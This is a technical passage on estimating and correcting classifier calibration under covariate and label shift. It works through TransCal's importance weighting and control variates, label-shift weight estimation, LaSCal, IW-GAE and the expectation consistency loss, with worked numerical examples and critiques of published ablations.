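$$\tilde E(T, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[\hat w(x)^{\lambda}\, L_{\text{ECE}}(z/T,\, y)\bigr].$$

The domain classifier wasn't trained on the validation images, so it can't have memorised them. But it was trained on source images whose labels the adapted network had learned, and the features of those images may be more distinctive than those of the validation images. If so, the classifier will treat the validation images as too similar to the target and make their weights too large. Checking whether the validation weights average about 1 would reveal this.

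The exponent greatly reduced the largest weights in the two tasks for which Wang and colleagues show them. When the domain shifted from art to real-world photographs, the learned $\lambda$ was 0.67, and the largest weight fell from about 40 to about 12. When it shifted from product pictures to art, $\lambda$ was 0.53, and the largest weight fell from about 300 to about 20. The weights were this large even though the networks had already gone through domain adaptation.

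### How control variates work

Suppose $u$ is an estimate of an unknown quantity, and $t$ is another number computed from the same sample, whose true mean $\tau$ is known. If $u$ tends to be high when $t$ is high, and $t$ is above $\tau$ in this sample, then $u$ is probably too high as well. One can therefore subtract a multiple of the excess:

$$u^* = u - \beta\,(t - \tau).$$

For any fixed $\beta$, this leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged, because $t - \tau$ averages zero over repeated samples. The variance becomes

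$$\operatorname{Var}(u^*) = \operatorname{Var}(u) - 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(u,t) + \beta^2\operatorname{Var}(t),$$

which is smallest at $\beta = \operatorname{Cov}(u,t)/\operatorname{Var}(t)$. There it equals $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(u)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $u$ and $t$. A correlation of 0.7 halves the variance, and one of 0.95 cuts it by 90%.

Take again the unlucky sample from the easy/hard example, with 10 hard inputs among 100 instead of 20. The weighted number of right answers, divided by 100, gives an accuracy of 44% on the target, where the truth is 66%. The weights in this sample average only 0.625, although their true mean is 1. Computing $\beta$ from the sample gives 0.58, so the adjusted estimate is

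$$0.4425 - 0.58 \times (0.625 - 1) = 0.66.$$

The adjustment is exactly right here because the sample had the wrong mix of easy and hard inputs but the right accuracy on each group. It can't correct the accuracy within a group if that is off by chance.

TransCal uses the weight itself as one control variate, with a mean of 1. The other is whether the model's prediction on a source example is right. The true mean of that quantity is the source accuracy, which Wang and colleagues replace with the model's confidence $c$ on the source, because confidence and accuracy are equal for a perfectly calibrated model. TransCal applies the two adjustments in turn:

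$$u^* = u - \beta_1(\bar w - 1), \qquad u^{**} = u^* - \beta_2(\bar r - c),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight and $\bar r$ the share of right predictions on the validation examples.

The table shows how much each adjustment can contribute in the easy/hard example. It gives the standard deviation of the estimated target accuracy with 100 source examples, calculated from the true weights and true source accuracy with large-sample formulas.

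| Estimate of target accuracy | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Weighted right answers divided by 100 | 12.4 |
| Weighted right answers divided by the total weight | 8.9 |
| Adjusted for the average weight | 8.8 |
| Adjusted for the average weight, then for source accuracy | 6.7 |
| Adjusted for both at once, with the best pair of coefficients | 6.4 |

Adjusting for the average weight is hardly better than dividing by the total weight. A temperature fitted by weighted NLL already has the benefit of that division, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the weights. Adjusting for source accuracy is a real improvement, but it requires knowing that accuracy from somewhere other than the sample.

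Wang and colleagues prefer adjusting in turn because their analysis allows for the possibility that adjusting for both at once won't reduce the variance. But with the best coefficients, adjusting for both at once does at least as well as adjusting in turn or not adjusting at all, because setting both coefficients to zero gives the original estimate and adjusting in turn amounts to one particular pair of coefficients. The paper writes the variance after the joint adjustment as the original variance plus a remainder and doesn't determine the remainder's sign, but by this argument the remainder can't be positive. In practice both coefficients are estimated, so adjusting in turn can still do better on real data.

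### The adjustment for source accuracy

Replacing the source accuracy with $c$ is valid only if the model is calibrated on the source, at least on average, and the published algorithm has no step that ensures this. In the easy/hard example, the raw confidence is 88% and the source accuracy is 84%. With $c = 0.88$, the formula corrects for the four points of overconfidence as if they were sampling error. This raises the estimate of target accuracy from 66% to 72%, an error that more data would not remove.

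Fitting the source temperature first would remove the overconfidence, but if the fit uses the same validation examples, the average confidence will be close to $\bar r$ (in the easy/hard example, exactly equal to it). Then $\bar r - c$ is close to zero and the adjustment does almost nothing. The adjustment is useful only when $c$ contains information from other labelled source data, such as a separate calibration set.

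The paper also doesn't specify whether $c$ is the confidence before scaling or at the candidate temperature. If $c$ changes with $T$, the error in the adjustment does too, which can move the minimum. The safest choice is a fixed estimate of source accuracy from a separate set of labelled examples, because it doesn't use the model's confidence.

### The ablation

Wang and colleagues tested TransCal without the exponent and then without the control variates, using CDAN networks on nine Office-Home tasks. The average ECE was 13.5% for full TransCal, 14.5% without the exponent and 18.6% without the control variates, compared with 16.8% for the source temperature.

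These averages contain a mistake that doesn't affect the ranking. In the rows for TransCal, the source temperature and the oracle, the last three task columns contain the wrong figures. The figures under "real-world to art" and "real-world to clip art" each belong to the next task, as the appendix shows, and the figure under "real-world to product" is the average over all twelve tasks. The table gives averages recomputed from the individual tasks.

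| ECE in % | Nine tasks, as published | Nine tasks, recomputed | All twelve tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 26.8 | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| Source temperature | 16.8 | 16.4 | 18.1 |
| TransCal without control variates | 18.6 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| TransCal without the exponent | 14.5 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| TransCal | 13.5 | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| Oracle temperature | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

TransCal has a recovery fraction of 36% on the recomputed nine-task averages. It beats the source temperature on eight of the twelve tasks. Its worst result is on the shift from product pictures to clip art, where its ECE is 40.4%, compared with 32.9% for the source temperature and 42.1% without scaling.

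Weighting without control variates therefore did worse than not weighting. Park and colleagues' method, which also has no variance reduction, did worse than the source temperature too, with a recomputed average of 19.0%. The result doesn't hold for every network. The appendix repeats the ablation for two other adaptation methods, MDD and MCD, on the six tasks that start from product pictures or real-world photographs. On these tasks, TransCal without control variates beat the source temperature, with 18.2% against 19.1% for MDD and 15.4% against 23.9% for MCD. It also did slightly better than TransCal without the exponent, so the control variates mattered more than the exponent for CDAN but not for MDD or MCD.

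A separate test with MDD compares control variates on five tasks, three from Office-Home and two from larger data sets, with ten runs each. The table shows the ECE and the reported spread between runs, both averaged over the five tasks.

| Control variates | Average ECE in % | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | ±3.7 |
| Weight only | 11.0 | ±3.0 |
| Source correctness only | 10.8 | ±2.2 |
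| Both at once | 10.9 | ±2.5 |
| Both in turn, as in TransCal | 10.8 | ±1.5 |

Adding a second control variate hardly changes the average ECE, but adjusting for both in turn makes the results considerably more stable. Over half of the improvement in the average comes from one task, art to clip art, where the ECE fell from 20.9% to 13.5%.

Neither test includes the simplest comparison, a temperature fitted by minimising NLL with the same weights. The source temperature minimises an unweighted NLL, while every version of TransCal minimises a weighted ECE, so comparing them changes both the loss and the weighting. The version without control variates also keeps the free exponent, which causes a separate problem.

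### Weighting ECE bin by bin

ECE takes an absolute value in each bin, so it is not an average over examples, and the importance-weighting identity doesn't apply to it directly. Wang and colleagues still write $\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w^\lambda L_{\text{ECE}}]$, which requires an ECE for each example, but they never define one.

One could give each example the unweighted gap of its bin, so that the weights only change how much each bin counts. In the easy/hard example, all inputs are in one bin. At the source temperature of 1.21, the unweighted gap in that bin is zero, so the weighted error is zero for any weights. The method would then return 1.21, although the target ECE at that temperature is 0.18.

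Another reading uses the distance between a prediction's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 66% of the time, the average distance is smallest at a confidence of 100%, so the fitted temperature goes to zero. TransCal's results rule out this reading, because such a temperature would leave an overconfident network worse calibrated than no scaling at all.

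The correct form weights the examples within each bin before taking the absolute value:

$$\widehat{\text{ECE}}_q = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\,\sum_{m=1}^{M}\,\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m} w_i\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i = y_i\} - \hat p_i\bigr)\Bigr|,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the confidence of the prediction $\hat y_i$. Each inner sum is an ordinary weighted sum, so the identity applies to it. In the easy/hard example at the source temperature, the weighted accuracy in the bin is 66% and the confidence 84%, which gives the correct ECE of 0.18.

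The released code, in thuml's *TransCal* repository, may do this, but its instructions don't define the weighted error. The objection therefore concerns the published formula and the bounds that Wang and colleagues derive from it. Those bounds would hold for a loss such as the Brier score.

If one weights the bins but not the examples inside them, the error in the gap at any confidence level is at most the difference between the model's source and target accuracy at that level. Weighting the bins is therefore enough if accuracy at each confidence level is the same in both domains. Dong and colleagues build their expectation consistency loss from this kind of difference, averaged over the target's scores. To estimate it without target labels, they train an additional classification layer on the frozen network and use that layer's label probabilities for each input.

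Even the correct form overestimates the ECE in small samples, because the absolute value turns random errors in either direction into a positive gap. In the easy/hard example with 100 source examples, the estimate at the oracle temperature averages about 0.07, although the true target ECE there is zero. The overestimate gets worse with several bins, since each bin has fewer examples.

Control variates can reduce this noise if we apply them to the signed sum in each bin before taking the absolute value. In the unlucky sample with 10 hard inputs, weighting within the bin gives an accuracy of 71% and a temperature of 2.26. Adjusting the signed gap for the average weight gives 66% and a temperature of 3.02, the same as the oracle's.

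Minimising ECE over $T$ is also awkward in practice, because changing $T$ changes the confidences, which moves examples between bins and makes the ECE jump. An optimiser that moves in small steps can stop at a local minimum, and the result may depend on the starting temperature. Searching a grid of temperatures avoids this. Weighted NLL has a single minimum in $1/T$ and doesn't need bins, so it is more convenient for fitting the temperature. The weighted ECE can then serve as a check.

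### The search over the exponent

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponent reduces bias by making the weights smaller, because their bound on the bias of the estimated ECE contains the factor $(M+1)^4$, where $M$ is the limit on the weights. But the bound also contains the squared error of the domain classifier's probabilities. Flattening the weights changes the probabilities that they imply, so this error can grow while $M$ shrinks. At $\lambda = 0$ every weight is 1, and the method has the full bias of the source temperature.

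A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper made a similar point, that limiting the weights may introduce additional bias even if it lowers the overall error. Wang and colleagues stressed the overall error in their response, and the reviewer was satisfied and recommended acceptance. That defence is reasonable for flattening in general, which gives up some correctness for stability, but it doesn't justify choosing $\lambda$ by minimising the estimated ECE.

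The easy/hard example makes the difficulty clear. With exact proportions and the correct weighted ECE, each exponent has a temperature at which the estimated error is zero:

| $\lambda$ | Weights (easy, hard) | Fitted accuracy | Temperature | Estimated ECE | True target ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 84% | 1.21 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 2 | 75% | 1.82 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.25, 4 | 66% | 3.02 | 0 | 0 |

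The estimated ECE is the same in all three rows, so minimising it can't distinguish the right answer from the source temperature. Each estimate measures calibration on a different mix of inputs, and only the mix at $\lambda = 1$ is the target's. On real data the minimum will usually be unique, but it will be at the exponent whose mix of inputs is easiest to calibrate with one temperature, or where the noise happens to cancel, and neither has much to do with accuracy on the target.

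Flattening also shrinks the weights as a whole. If the true weights average 1, their powers average less than 1 for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, provided the weights vary. For two Gaussians with variance 1 and means $m$ apart, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[w^\lambda] = e^{-\lambda(1-\lambda)m^2/2}.$$

At $m = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the average weight is 0.61. If the model had the same calibration gap everywhere, the unadjusted estimate would be 39% too low, and a search for the smallest estimate would select $\lambda = 0.5$, where the average weight is lowest. The two learned exponents that Wang and colleagues report, 0.67 and 0.53, are fairly close to 0.5. This is weak evidence that the low average weight influenced them, because a sensible compromise between bias and variance could also be in this range.

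TransCal's control variate for the weights corrects the shrinkage because it uses a mean of 1, even though flattened weights have a different mean. For example, if the gap is a constant 0.10 and the weights average 0.61, the unadjusted estimate is 0.061, $\beta_1$ is 0.10, and the adjusted estimate is $0.061 + 0.10 \times 0.39 = 0.10$, which is correct. In general, the adjustment has the same effect as replacing the flattened weights with new ones that average exactly 1.

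This control variate also reverses some of the flattening. In the easy/hard example at $\lambda = 0.5$, adjusting the signed gap is equivalent to changing the weights from 0.5 and 2 to about 0.42 and 3.3. The fitted accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, closer to the true 66%. So when $\lambda$ is below 1, the control variate systematically shifts the estimate as well as reducing its variance.

This may explain part of the ablation result. Without control variates, the search can lower the estimated ECE by shrinking the weights, so variance isn't the only reason that version did poorly. Shrinkage alone probably doesn't explain why it did worse than the source temperature, because in the easy/hard example, any exponent between 0 and 1 gives a temperature between the source temperature and the oracle's, which is better than the source temperature.

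Dividing by the sum of the flattened weights, as in the correct form of the weighted ECE, removes the shrinkage without a control variate. We still need a better criterion for choosing $\lambda$, and Park and colleagues' method contains one. When the source and target samples are the same size, $\lambda$ is one over the temperature they give the domain classifier, so fitting that temperature on held-out domain labels also sets $\lambda$. An exponent chosen this way does reduce bias when the domain classifier is overconfident. Whether to flatten the weights further to reduce variance is a separate decision, which one can judge by the estimated effect on the loss under the unflattened weights.

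### Limits and later work

None of the four published reviews mentions the problem of averaging an absolute value. One reviewer criticised Wang and colleagues for correcting only the confidence in the predicted class, and only with a single temperature. Vector and matrix scaling did worse in the experiments, and the paper attributes matrix scaling's result to overfitting. The reviewer considered this comparison unfair because regularisation can prevent the overfitting, and TransCal needs its own measures to control the weights. Applying the weights to a regularised version of vector scaling would have been a better test.

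Wang and colleagues expect TransCal to have difficulty when the domains remain very different after adaptation, or when either data set is too small for reliable weights. *Pseudo-Calibration*, a later method for adapted networks, lists the unreliability of importance weighting first among the drawbacks of this whole approach.

Wang and colleagues also leave open how well TransCal performs under label shift, especially when some classes are much rarer than others. For label shift, *LaSCal* derives what it describes as the first consistent estimator of calibration error that needs no target labels. A consistent estimator approaches the true value as data accumulate. Under covariate shift, the bin-by-bin formula is also consistent for a fixed set of bins, if the weights are correct and their average square is finite.

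## Weighting classes, groups or confidence levels instead of inputs

The density ratio between two collections of photographs is a function of thousands of pixel values, but the ratio between their class frequencies is just one number per class and can often be estimated well from a few thousand examples. Several methods therefore compare source and target over classes, groups of inputs or confidence levels. These methods also assume that the two domains are alike within each class, group or level, at least in how often the model is right.

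### Class ratios from predicted classes

Label shift makes this assumption for classes. If the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, the weight of a source example depends only on its label:

$$\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)} = \frac{q(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{p(y)\,p(x\mid y)} = \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = w(y).$$

The target has no labels, so $q(y)$ is unknown. One can run the classifier on the target and count its predictions, but the count includes its mistakes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, correct the count with error rates measured on the source. Since the inputs within a class haven't changed, the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates as before. The share of target inputs that it assigns to class $i$ is therefore

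$$q(\hat y = i) = \sum_j p(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\,q(y = j) = \sum_j p(\hat y = i,\, y = j)\,w_j.$$

We can estimate the left-hand side from unlabelled target inputs and the joint frequencies on the right from labelled source data. With $K$ classes, this gives $K$ linear equations in $K$ unknown weights.

For example, suppose the source has two equally common classes, the classifier is right on 90% of each, and it assigns 66% of the target inputs to class 1. If $s$ is the true share of class 1 in the target, then $0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.66$, so $s = 0.7$. The weights are $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ for class 1 and $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ for class 2.

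The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated or even very accurate, but a poor one makes the estimate of $s$ less precise. With 1,000 target inputs, chance typically moves the predicted share by about 1.5 percentage points, which moves the estimate by about 2 points. If the classifier were right on only 60% of each class, the estimate would typically be off by about 8 points. At 50%, the predictions would contain no information about $s$.

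Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound with the same dependence. The squared error of the weights is at most a multiple of $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint frequencies. In this example, $\sigma$ falls from 0.4 at 90% accuracy to 0.1 at 60%, which makes the bound 16 times as large. With 100 equally common classes, $\sigma$ can't exceed 0.01 even for a perfect classifier, so large label sets need far more data.

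The class weights can replace density ratios when fitting the weighted temperature, as in Pampari and Ermon's CIFAR-10 experiment. They also preserve more of the effective sample size, which in the example is about 86 for 100 source examples. If the source has $K$ equally common classes, the large-sample effective size can't fall below $n/K$, however much the class frequencies change.

### Using the probabilities as well

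Counting predicted classes ignores how sure the classifier was. An older method, which Saerens and colleagues published in 2002, uses the predicted probabilities in an expectation-maximisation (EM) loop. It starts with all class weights at 1, and each round has two steps:

1. Multiply the class probabilities of every target input by the current weights and rescale them to add up to one.
2. Average the results over the target to get new class shares, and divide these by the source shares to get new weights.

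Suppose the classifier in the example always gives its predicted class a probability of 90%, which is correct on the source. The estimated share of class 1 rises from 50% to 62.8%, 67.3% and 68.9% in the first three rounds, then approaches 70%.

EM uses the classifier's probabilities as if they were correct, so they have to be calibrated on the source. If the classifier gave probabilities of 99% but was right 90% of the time, the loop would settle at 66.3%, because it would treat nearly all the predictions as correct. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) puts the two approaches into one framework, in which both match distributions of the classifier's outputs. The error-rate method gets its calibration from the table of source errors, while EM needs a separate calibration step, which the source labels make possible. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) report in *Label Shift Estimation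 With Incremental Prior Update* that earlier work found EM the most accurate method when the calibration includes a correction for bias towards particular classes.

Their own method, LEIP, requires a weaker form of calibration. It accepts the most confident predictions on the target as correct and counts their classes. It then takes the remaining inputs from most to least confident, adjusts each one's probabilities to the class shares counted so far, and adds the resulting prediction to the count. A last pass repeats the adjustment for all inputs. LEIP estimated class shares better than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

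However, LEIP counts whole predictions, so it can keep the bias that the error-rate method removes. In the two-class example, an adjustment changes a prediction only if one class weight is more than nine times the other, so LEIP would return 66%. The example is a hard case for a method that ranks inputs by confidence, because all the inputs have the same confidence. But the same problem will occur with any classifier that makes many mistakes the adjustment can't reverse.

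### Correcting the probabilities themselves

Class weights also allow a more direct correction than a new temperature. By Bayes' rule, the target probabilities are

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{w(y)\,p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{k} w(k)\,p(k \mid x)}.$$

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best recalibration under label shift consists of recalibrating for the source and then correcting for the shift. The correction is still needed when the model is perfectly calibrated on the source. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) demonstrates this with a balanced source and a target in which one class makes up 80%, where even the true source probabilities are miscalibrated. Recalibration with estimated class weights worked almost exactly as well as with the true ones.

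In the two-class example, a prediction of class 1 at 90% becomes 95.5%, and a prediction of class 2 at 90% becomes 79.4%. These are the correct frequencies in the target. No temperature can produce them, because any temperature gives both predictions the same confidence. The usual ECE doesn't reveal the problem, because it pools both kinds of prediction and 90% of them are right on average.

The correction can change the predicted class. For example, an input's probability of class 1 rises from 35% in the source domain to 56% in the target. If label shift holds and the weights are correct, such changes improve accuracy on average. Keeping the old predictions is therefore not an advantage in itself, though it may be required, for instance when regulators have approved a model's existing decisions.

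### LaSCal: calibration error without target labels

*LaSCal* keeps the single temperature and uses the class weights to estimate how that temperature affects calibration on the target. It measures class-wise calibration, which compares the probability given to each class, whether or not the model predicts that class, with how often the class occurs. An earlier version of the estimator, in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023), measured canonical calibration, a stricter condition that requires all the class probabilities to be right together.

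For a class $c$ and a bin $B$ of the probabilities $z_c$ given to that class, Bayes' rule gives

$$q(y = c \mid z_c \in B) = \frac{w_c \; p(z_c \in B,\; y = c)}{q(z_c \in B)}.$$

The numerator requires only source labels and the class weight, and the denominator requires only unlabelled target inputs. The table shows this calculation for class 1 in the two-class example.

| Probability given to class 1 | Source examples that are in the bin and in class 1 | Multiplied by 1.4 | Target inputs in the bin | Estimated frequency of class 1 |
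|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 63% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 7% | 34% | 21% |

To fit $T$, LaSCal repeats this calculation for all classes at each candidate temperature and chooses the temperature with the smallest estimated error. With squared gaps, the best temperature in this example is the model's current one, which leaves gaps of about 5 points for one kind of prediction and 11 for the other. Temperature scaling becomes useful under label shift when the classes that become more common are harder or easier than those that become less common, so that overall accuracy changes.

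Minimising the class-wise error has a weakness that *LaSCal* doesn't discuss. An infinite temperature gives every class a probability of $1/K$. If all $K$ classes are equally common in the target, as they are in the paper's main tests, these probabilities are perfectly calibrated class by class but useless as confidences. A very high finite temperature can also give a low measured error if the bins are coarse. With 100 classes and 15 equally filled bins, each bin holds about 7% of the inputs and each class makes up 1% of them. Even if a class fell entirely into one bin, it would make up 15% of that bin, so a probability near 1% would be 14 points off in that bin and one point off in the others.

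This may explain why LaSCal chose much higher temperatures than related methods on CIFAR-100, though its developers suspect the optimisation process. A simple safeguard is to estimate target accuracy by weighting correct source predictions by $w(y)$, and to reject any temperature that gives an average confidence far from that estimate. LaSCal also has a version for the confidence of the predicted class, in which flat predictions would appear as severe underconfidence.

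*LaSCal* tested the reliability of the estimate on Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue with and without tumours. Healthy images outnumbered tumour images by five to one in the source, and the target was shifted in steps until it had four tumour images for each healthy one. The estimate stayed close to the error computed with labels, although it varied more as the shift grew. It was too high with only 1,000 images per domain, and the paper gives about 4,000 as sufficient. It worked best when the source and target samples were the same size. Of the methods for estimating class weights, a regularised version of the error-rate method performed best overall. If a class is rare in the source, its weight can be unreliable.

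### Whether label shift can be tested

Suppose the target domain has worse cameras, and accuracy in the two-class example falls from 90% to 70% in each class while the classes stay equally common. The classifier still assigns half of the inputs to class 1, so the equations return weights of 1. LaSCal then estimates that 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are right, when only 70% are. Weights based only on class ratios can't correct for the classes becoming harder to tell apart.

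Unlabelled data can expose some failures of this kind. Under label shift, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source's classes,

$$q(x) = \sum_y q(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

and only the proportions are free. Covariate shift has no comparable implication, because it allows any distribution of inputs. One can therefore weight the source examples by $w(y)$ and train a domain classifier on the weighted source and the target. If it can still tell them apart on held-out inputs, label shift doesn't hold exactly. In the example, the poor image quality would probably give the new cameras away. A domain classifier that passes this test doesn't prove label shift, but one that fails it disproves it. An impossible solution is another warning. If the classifier assigned 95% of the target to class 1, the equation would put the true share at 106%.

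Lipton and colleagues propose a different test, which checks whether the predicted classes have the same distribution in both domains. It detects a change in class frequencies on the assumption that any shift is label shift, but it doesn't test that assumption. They suggest judging the kind of shift by the direction of causation. Label shift is plausible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift is plausible when the input causes the label.

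The weights also require every class in the target to occur in the source. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) looks at groups of patients whose tumours were classified under different standards. When the target's standard did not include one of the classes, the study's estimation and detection procedures didn't reveal the mismatch, and it had to be identified from the data's documentation.

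### IW-GAE: accuracy by group

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that a perfect solution to any one of three problems (estimating class shares, calibrating a classifier and predicting its accuracy) would solve the other two. For example, someone who can estimate a model's accuracy on any group of target inputs can calibrate the model by estimating its accuracy on the inputs with a confidence of about 80% and reporting that estimate in place of the 80%.

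Joo and Klabjan (2024) build on this idea in *IW-GAE* (importance-weighted group accuracy estimation), which assumes covariate shift. They first divide the target logits by a number $t$ between 0.85 and 1.10, because overall confidence often differs between domains. They then pool the confidences of source and target inputs and split the pool into ten groups of equal size. Each target input gets the estimated accuracy of its group as its confidence. The predicted class stays the same, but only ten different confidences are possible.

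They use groups because one label shows only whether one prediction was right. They prove that a group's average estimates the accuracy of its members better than the individual labels do, unless those accuracies differ a great deal. The result still holds for a group that mixes accuracies of 60% and 90%.

Write $p(G)$ and $q(G)$ for the shares of source and target inputs in a group $G$. The estimated target accuracy of the group is

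$$\hat A_q(G) = \frac{p(G)}{q(G)}\;\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat y = y\} \,\big|\, G\bigr].$$

Joo and Klabjan avoid estimating $w$ for every input. They sort the inputs into ten bins by the output of a domain classifier and give each bin one weight. The correct weight for a bin is its share of the target inputs divided by its share of the source inputs. Counting the inputs in each bin gives a confidence interval for that weight, and they then have to pick a value inside each interval.

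They pick the values by estimating the source accuracy of the group in two ways. The direct estimate, $\hat A_p(G)$, is the share of right answers among labelled source examples. The indirect estimate takes the target accuracy implied by the weights, assumes that it applies to every input in the group, and converts it back to the source with $1/w$. The chosen weights minimise the squared difference:

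$$\min_w \left( \hat A_p(G) - \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\tfrac{1}{w(x)} \,\middle|\, G\right] \mathbb{E}_p\bigl[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat y = y\} \,\big|\, G\bigr] \right)^2.$$

The weights must stay in their intervals and nearly satisfy two conditions that hold for the true density ratio: $\mathbb{E}_p[w \mid G] = q(G)/p(G)$ and $\mathbb{E}_q[1/w \mid G] = p(G)/q(G)$. An outer search selects the $t$ with the smallest total difference over all groups.

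### What the optimisation prefers

Substituting the last condition into the indirect estimate turns it into $\hat A_q(G)$, the estimated target accuracy. Apart from the small tolerances, the method therefore chooses the weights that bring the group's estimated target accuracy as close as possible to its source accuracy.

In the easy/hard example, all inputs have the same confidence, so they can form one group, with one bin for easy inputs and one for hard ones. Two pairs of weights satisfy both conditions. With the correct pair, 0.25 and 4, the estimates of source accuracy are 84% and 66%. With weights of 1 and 1, both estimates are 84%. The optimisation favours the wrong pair, 1 and 1, and only the confidence intervals can rule it out.

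The assumption that every input in a group has the same accuracy would similarly make weights unnecessary under covariate shift, because the group's accuracy would be the same on the source and the target.

In practice, a pull towards the source accuracy may still help, because it steadies noisy weights. In an ablation on four Office-Home tasks, the full method had an average ECE of 10.0%. Replacing the intervals with a fixed range from 1/6 to 6 raised it to 16.8%, and using the middle of each interval without any optimisation raised it to 24.7%. The intervals and the optimisation both seem to contribute. The ablation doesn't test using each group's source accuracy without weights, which would be an informative comparison.

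If $t$ differs from 1, the same photograph can belong to one group as a source input and to another as a target input. The formula for $\hat A_q(G)$ is then no longer exact, even with perfect weights.

Joo and Klabjan prove two bounds. The error in a group's target accuracy is at most its error in source accuracy multiplied by the largest weight and by $(q(G)/p(G))^2$. The error in source accuracy is, with high probability, at most the minimised difference plus a sampling error plus

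$$\frac{q(G)}{2\,p(G)}\left( \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[(\mathbf{1}\{\hat y = y\} - \hat A_q(G))^2 \,\big|\, G\bigr] + \frac{1}{w_{\min}^2} \right),$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight. More data don't remove this last term. For a group that is equally common in both domains, the weights average 1, so $w_{\min}$ is at most 1 and the term is at least one half. The guarantee then allows an error of 50 percentage points even if the two estimates agree perfectly. In the easy/hard example with correct weights, the term is about 8, for a quantity that can't exceed 1. The empirical support is better. Across 720 sets of weights on Office-Home, the errors in source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.8.

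One can test the equal-accuracy assumption on labelled source data by comparing, within each group, the accuracy on examples with high weights to the accuracy on those with low weights. In the easy/hard example the figures are 60% and 90%, so the assumption fails. The comparison requires enough source examples with high weights, and it can't test the covariate shift assumption.

### Expectation consistency

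IW-GAE works well if accuracy at a given confidence is similar in both domains. Dong and colleagues turn this property into a training objective. Let $a(x)$ be the true probability that the model's prediction on $x$ is right, and $\hat s$ its confidence. Under covariate shift $a(x)$ is the same in both domains. Their theorem for the predicted class states that accuracy at every confidence level carries over from source to target if and only if

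$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[a(x) \mid \hat s] = \mathbb{E}_{q}[a(x) \mid \hat s] \quad \text{for every } \hat s.$$

The theorem holds because confidence is a function of $x$, so accuracy at a confidence level is the average of $a(x)$ over the inputs at that level. Each side of the condition is therefore that accuracy in one domain. The theorem adds little beyond this definition, but it shows which quantity to estimate. A model trained on source labels can predict $a(x)$, and averaging its predictions in either domain requires only unlabelled inputs.

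When source and target overlap, importance weights show when the condition fails:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[a \mid \hat s] - \mathbb{E}_p[a \mid \hat s] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_p(w, a \mid \hat s)}{\mathbb{E}_p[w \mid \hat s]}.$$

In the easy/hard example, the covariance is $-0.18$ and the average weight is 1, so accuracy at the model's only confidence level falls from 84% in the source to 66% in the target.

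The expectation consistency loss is the average violation of the condition over the target's confidence levels:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q(\hat s)}\,\Bigl|\, \mathbb{E}_{p}[g(x) \mid \hat s] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[g(x) \mid \hat s] \,\Bigr|.$$

Here $g(x)$ is an estimate of $a(x)$ from an additional classification head, a small output layer on top of the network's features. Dong and colleagues freeze the rest of the network and train the head on source examples to predict whether the network's answer is right. They can also recalibrate the head on the source. In the easy/hard example, a good head returns 0.9 for easy inputs and 0.6 for hard ones. Its output averages 0.84 in the source and 0.66 in the target, so the loss is 0.18, the same as the target ECE at the source temperature.

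During training, they add this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy. Sharp bins would block the gradient, so each input belongs partly to several bins, mostly to those whose centres are near its confidence. Small batches give noisy averages, and the absolute difference between two noisy averages is biased, so the algorithm keeps running estimates of the source and target average in each bin and pulls the head's outputs towards them.

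Unlike a temperature, training can separate inputs that used to get the same confidence. If the network learned to give easy inputs 90% confidence and hard ones 60%, the loss would be zero and the network would be calibrated in both domains. But a zero loss doesn't guarantee calibration, because a network can be equally overconfident in both. Training also changes the predictions, and accuracy on the digit tasks changed by between −1.2 and +2.1 percentage points. The method is unsuitable for a hospital that can't retrain the model it bought.

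### How the loss can mislead

The loss is reliable only if the head is accurate. If the network's features don't distinguish easy inputs from hard ones, the head returns 0.84 for all of them, and the loss is zero while the target ECE is still 0.18. Dong and colleagues show that estimating the loss to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $B/\varepsilon^2$ examples with $B$ bins, about as many as estimating ECE takes. Their analysis treats the head's outputs as the true probabilities, so it accounts for noise in the averages but not for the head's errors.

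The published gradient passes only through the head's outputs and treats the bin memberships as fixed. Training can then lower the loss by changing the features until the head gives similar averages in both domains, without making the confidences more accurate. Source labels limit this for source inputs, but nothing corrects the head's outputs on target inputs.

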